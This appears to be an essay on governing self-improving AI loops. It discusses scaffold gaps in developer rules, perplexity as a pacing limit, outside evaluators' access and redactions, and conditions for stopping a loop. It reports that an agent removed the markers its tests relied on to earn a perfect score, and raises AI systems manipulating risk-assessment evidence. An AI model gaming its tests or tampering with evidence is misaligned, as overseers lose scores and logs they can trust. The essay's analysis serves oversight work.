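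This rule also has two gaps. A loop in which a person approves an occasional step may not count as fully autonomous. A loop that wraps a better scaffold around an already reported model produces no new model, so nothing clearly requires a new analysis. Anthropic could close the second gap by treating a large gain from a scaffold like a new model.

These rules are strictest for the most powerful loop. That is sensible as long as gains from improving the scaffold level off, as they have in the published experiments. If a scaffold alone could raise an open model above one of the companies' thresholds, the first two loops would matter much more, and the current rules would barely affect them.

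### Limits on the pace

On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Laboratories would have to show adequate safeguards before going past each limit, and the limits would change over time, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

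Their suggested yardstick, which came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σ ln p(xᵢ) ).

Here N is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in a test text, and p(xᵢ) is the probability the model gave the i-th token after seeing those before it. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one eighth has a perplexity of 8. If that probability rises to one quarter, the perplexity falls to 4. Unlike a percentage score, perplexity has no ceiling, and a laboratory can calculate it during training with little computation.

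But perplexity would not reflect gains made only in the scaffold, because the frozen model assigns the same probabilities to the same text after 80 rounds of self-editing as before. The Darwin Gödel Machine's scaffold changes tripled Claude 3.7 Sonnet's SWE-bench score without changing its perplexity.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic raised a broader form of this problem on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expects that a perplexity limit would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning. Such training rewards a model for completing tasks, so it can make the model far more useful without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A laboratory at its perplexity limit could therefore keep advancing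 through reinforcement learning or better scaffolds.

A better limit for loops would use new tasks and test the model with the best scaffold available. Anthropic's internal capability index, which combines benchmark results, could reflect gains from a better scaffold if the company ran the tests that way. But the result goes out of date whenever somebody improves the scaffold, so a model under the limit in March could be over it in June without further training.

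### Who checks the companies

METR's reviews show how much the terms of access matter. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or removed parts of it, but did neither. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July, as Anthropic claimed. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and thought the risk was low mainly because the models' abilities were limited. This is less reassuring for a self-improving system, because the loop is meant to remove those limits.

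For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic provided much more internal data. It then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. The concern is real, since publishing methods for faster AI research could speed up the race that the review is meant to inform. But because of the redactions, outsiders have to take METR's conclusion largely on trust.

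Anthropic and OpenAI have since let outside assessors work inside the company. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access like that of employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November, describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication. One complaint in *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* is that self-improvement was the only tracked category without outside evaluators when OpenAI assessed GPT-5.5. The new agreements may answer that complaint if their scopes include self-improvement.

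Anthropic compares its assessors to the examiners whom regulators station in banks. But METR can only publish what it finds and lacks a bank regulator's power to order a company to stop.

### When to stop

None of these rules specifies when an archive loop should stop, but the reasoning behind them and the failures of the published systems support four conditions.

The easiest rule to defend is that a loop should stop when its operators can no longer trust its scores or logs, though stopping the affected branch is usually enough. Anthropic recommends that, once AI systems do much of the work behind a risk assessment, developers consider whether those systems have manipulated the evidence. After agent 114 removed the markers its test depended on, further rounds would only have spent money on its descendants.

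Loops should also stop when people fall too far behind in reviewing them. Anthropic's filing warns that the company "may lose visibility" into some of its processes as AI does more of the work. The company's policy calls for keeping records of all critical development activity and using AI to search them for problems. A review backlog is easy to measure. If a loop makes 60 changes a day that need human review and reviewers can handle 20, a limit of 200 unreviewed changes stops the loop after five days. The operators can then hire reviewers, improve their automatic checks or slow the loop down.

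Any new kind of access should require a new decision about whether the loop may continue. Every published scaffold search has been limited by a frozen model, and connecting a loop to training code removes that limit. Connecting it to the internet removes most of the protection its container provides. Somebody has to make each connection, so this condition can be applied without relying on a forecast or a disputed measurement.

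The last condition, on pace, is the hardest to apply. When AI is accelerating AI progress, a developer should stop until someone outside the company accepts its argument that the risk is under control. Anthropic recommends that the whole industry make such arguments, ideally judged by third parties, but does not commit to waiting for one unilaterally. According to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), OpenAI has said that whether to proceed with rapid self-improvement must depend on keeping human control and on informed democratic choices. It has not explained how the public would make that choice.

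Some critics think rules like these are premature. Salvaggio argues that the recent gains are largest on tasks a computer can mark right or wrong, and that research requires more than this. He describes an experiment in which AI agents tackled research questions from unpublished conference papers, and the papers' human authors graded the results. The agents handled the engineering, but they did not recognise when an approach had failed and they should start again. If agents working alone still perform this badly, strict limits on autonomous loops would guard against something that hardly works yet. But METR's estimate concerns people and AI working together, so progress at a company could double even while its agents fail at independent research.

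Anthropic's argument about pausing alone is harder to answer. CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* notes that the company has said slowing down would probably be good if it could be done effectively. But a pause by one developer may only let another take the lead, which is a reason to want a shared limit on pace. A company can adopt the other three conditions without giving up much of its lead, so the argument is a weak objection to them.

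Rules for the largest developers could also burden small research groups, whose loops have been the main source of public knowledge about how such systems go wrong. Zhang and colleagues found agent 114 because they were free to run the search. An outside safety case for every university experiment would cost more than many of the experiments and would prevent some of them. A rule requiring a person to approve any edit to an agent's own logging would have taken them a few minutes to follow, and would probably have caught agent 114 before it received its perfect score.
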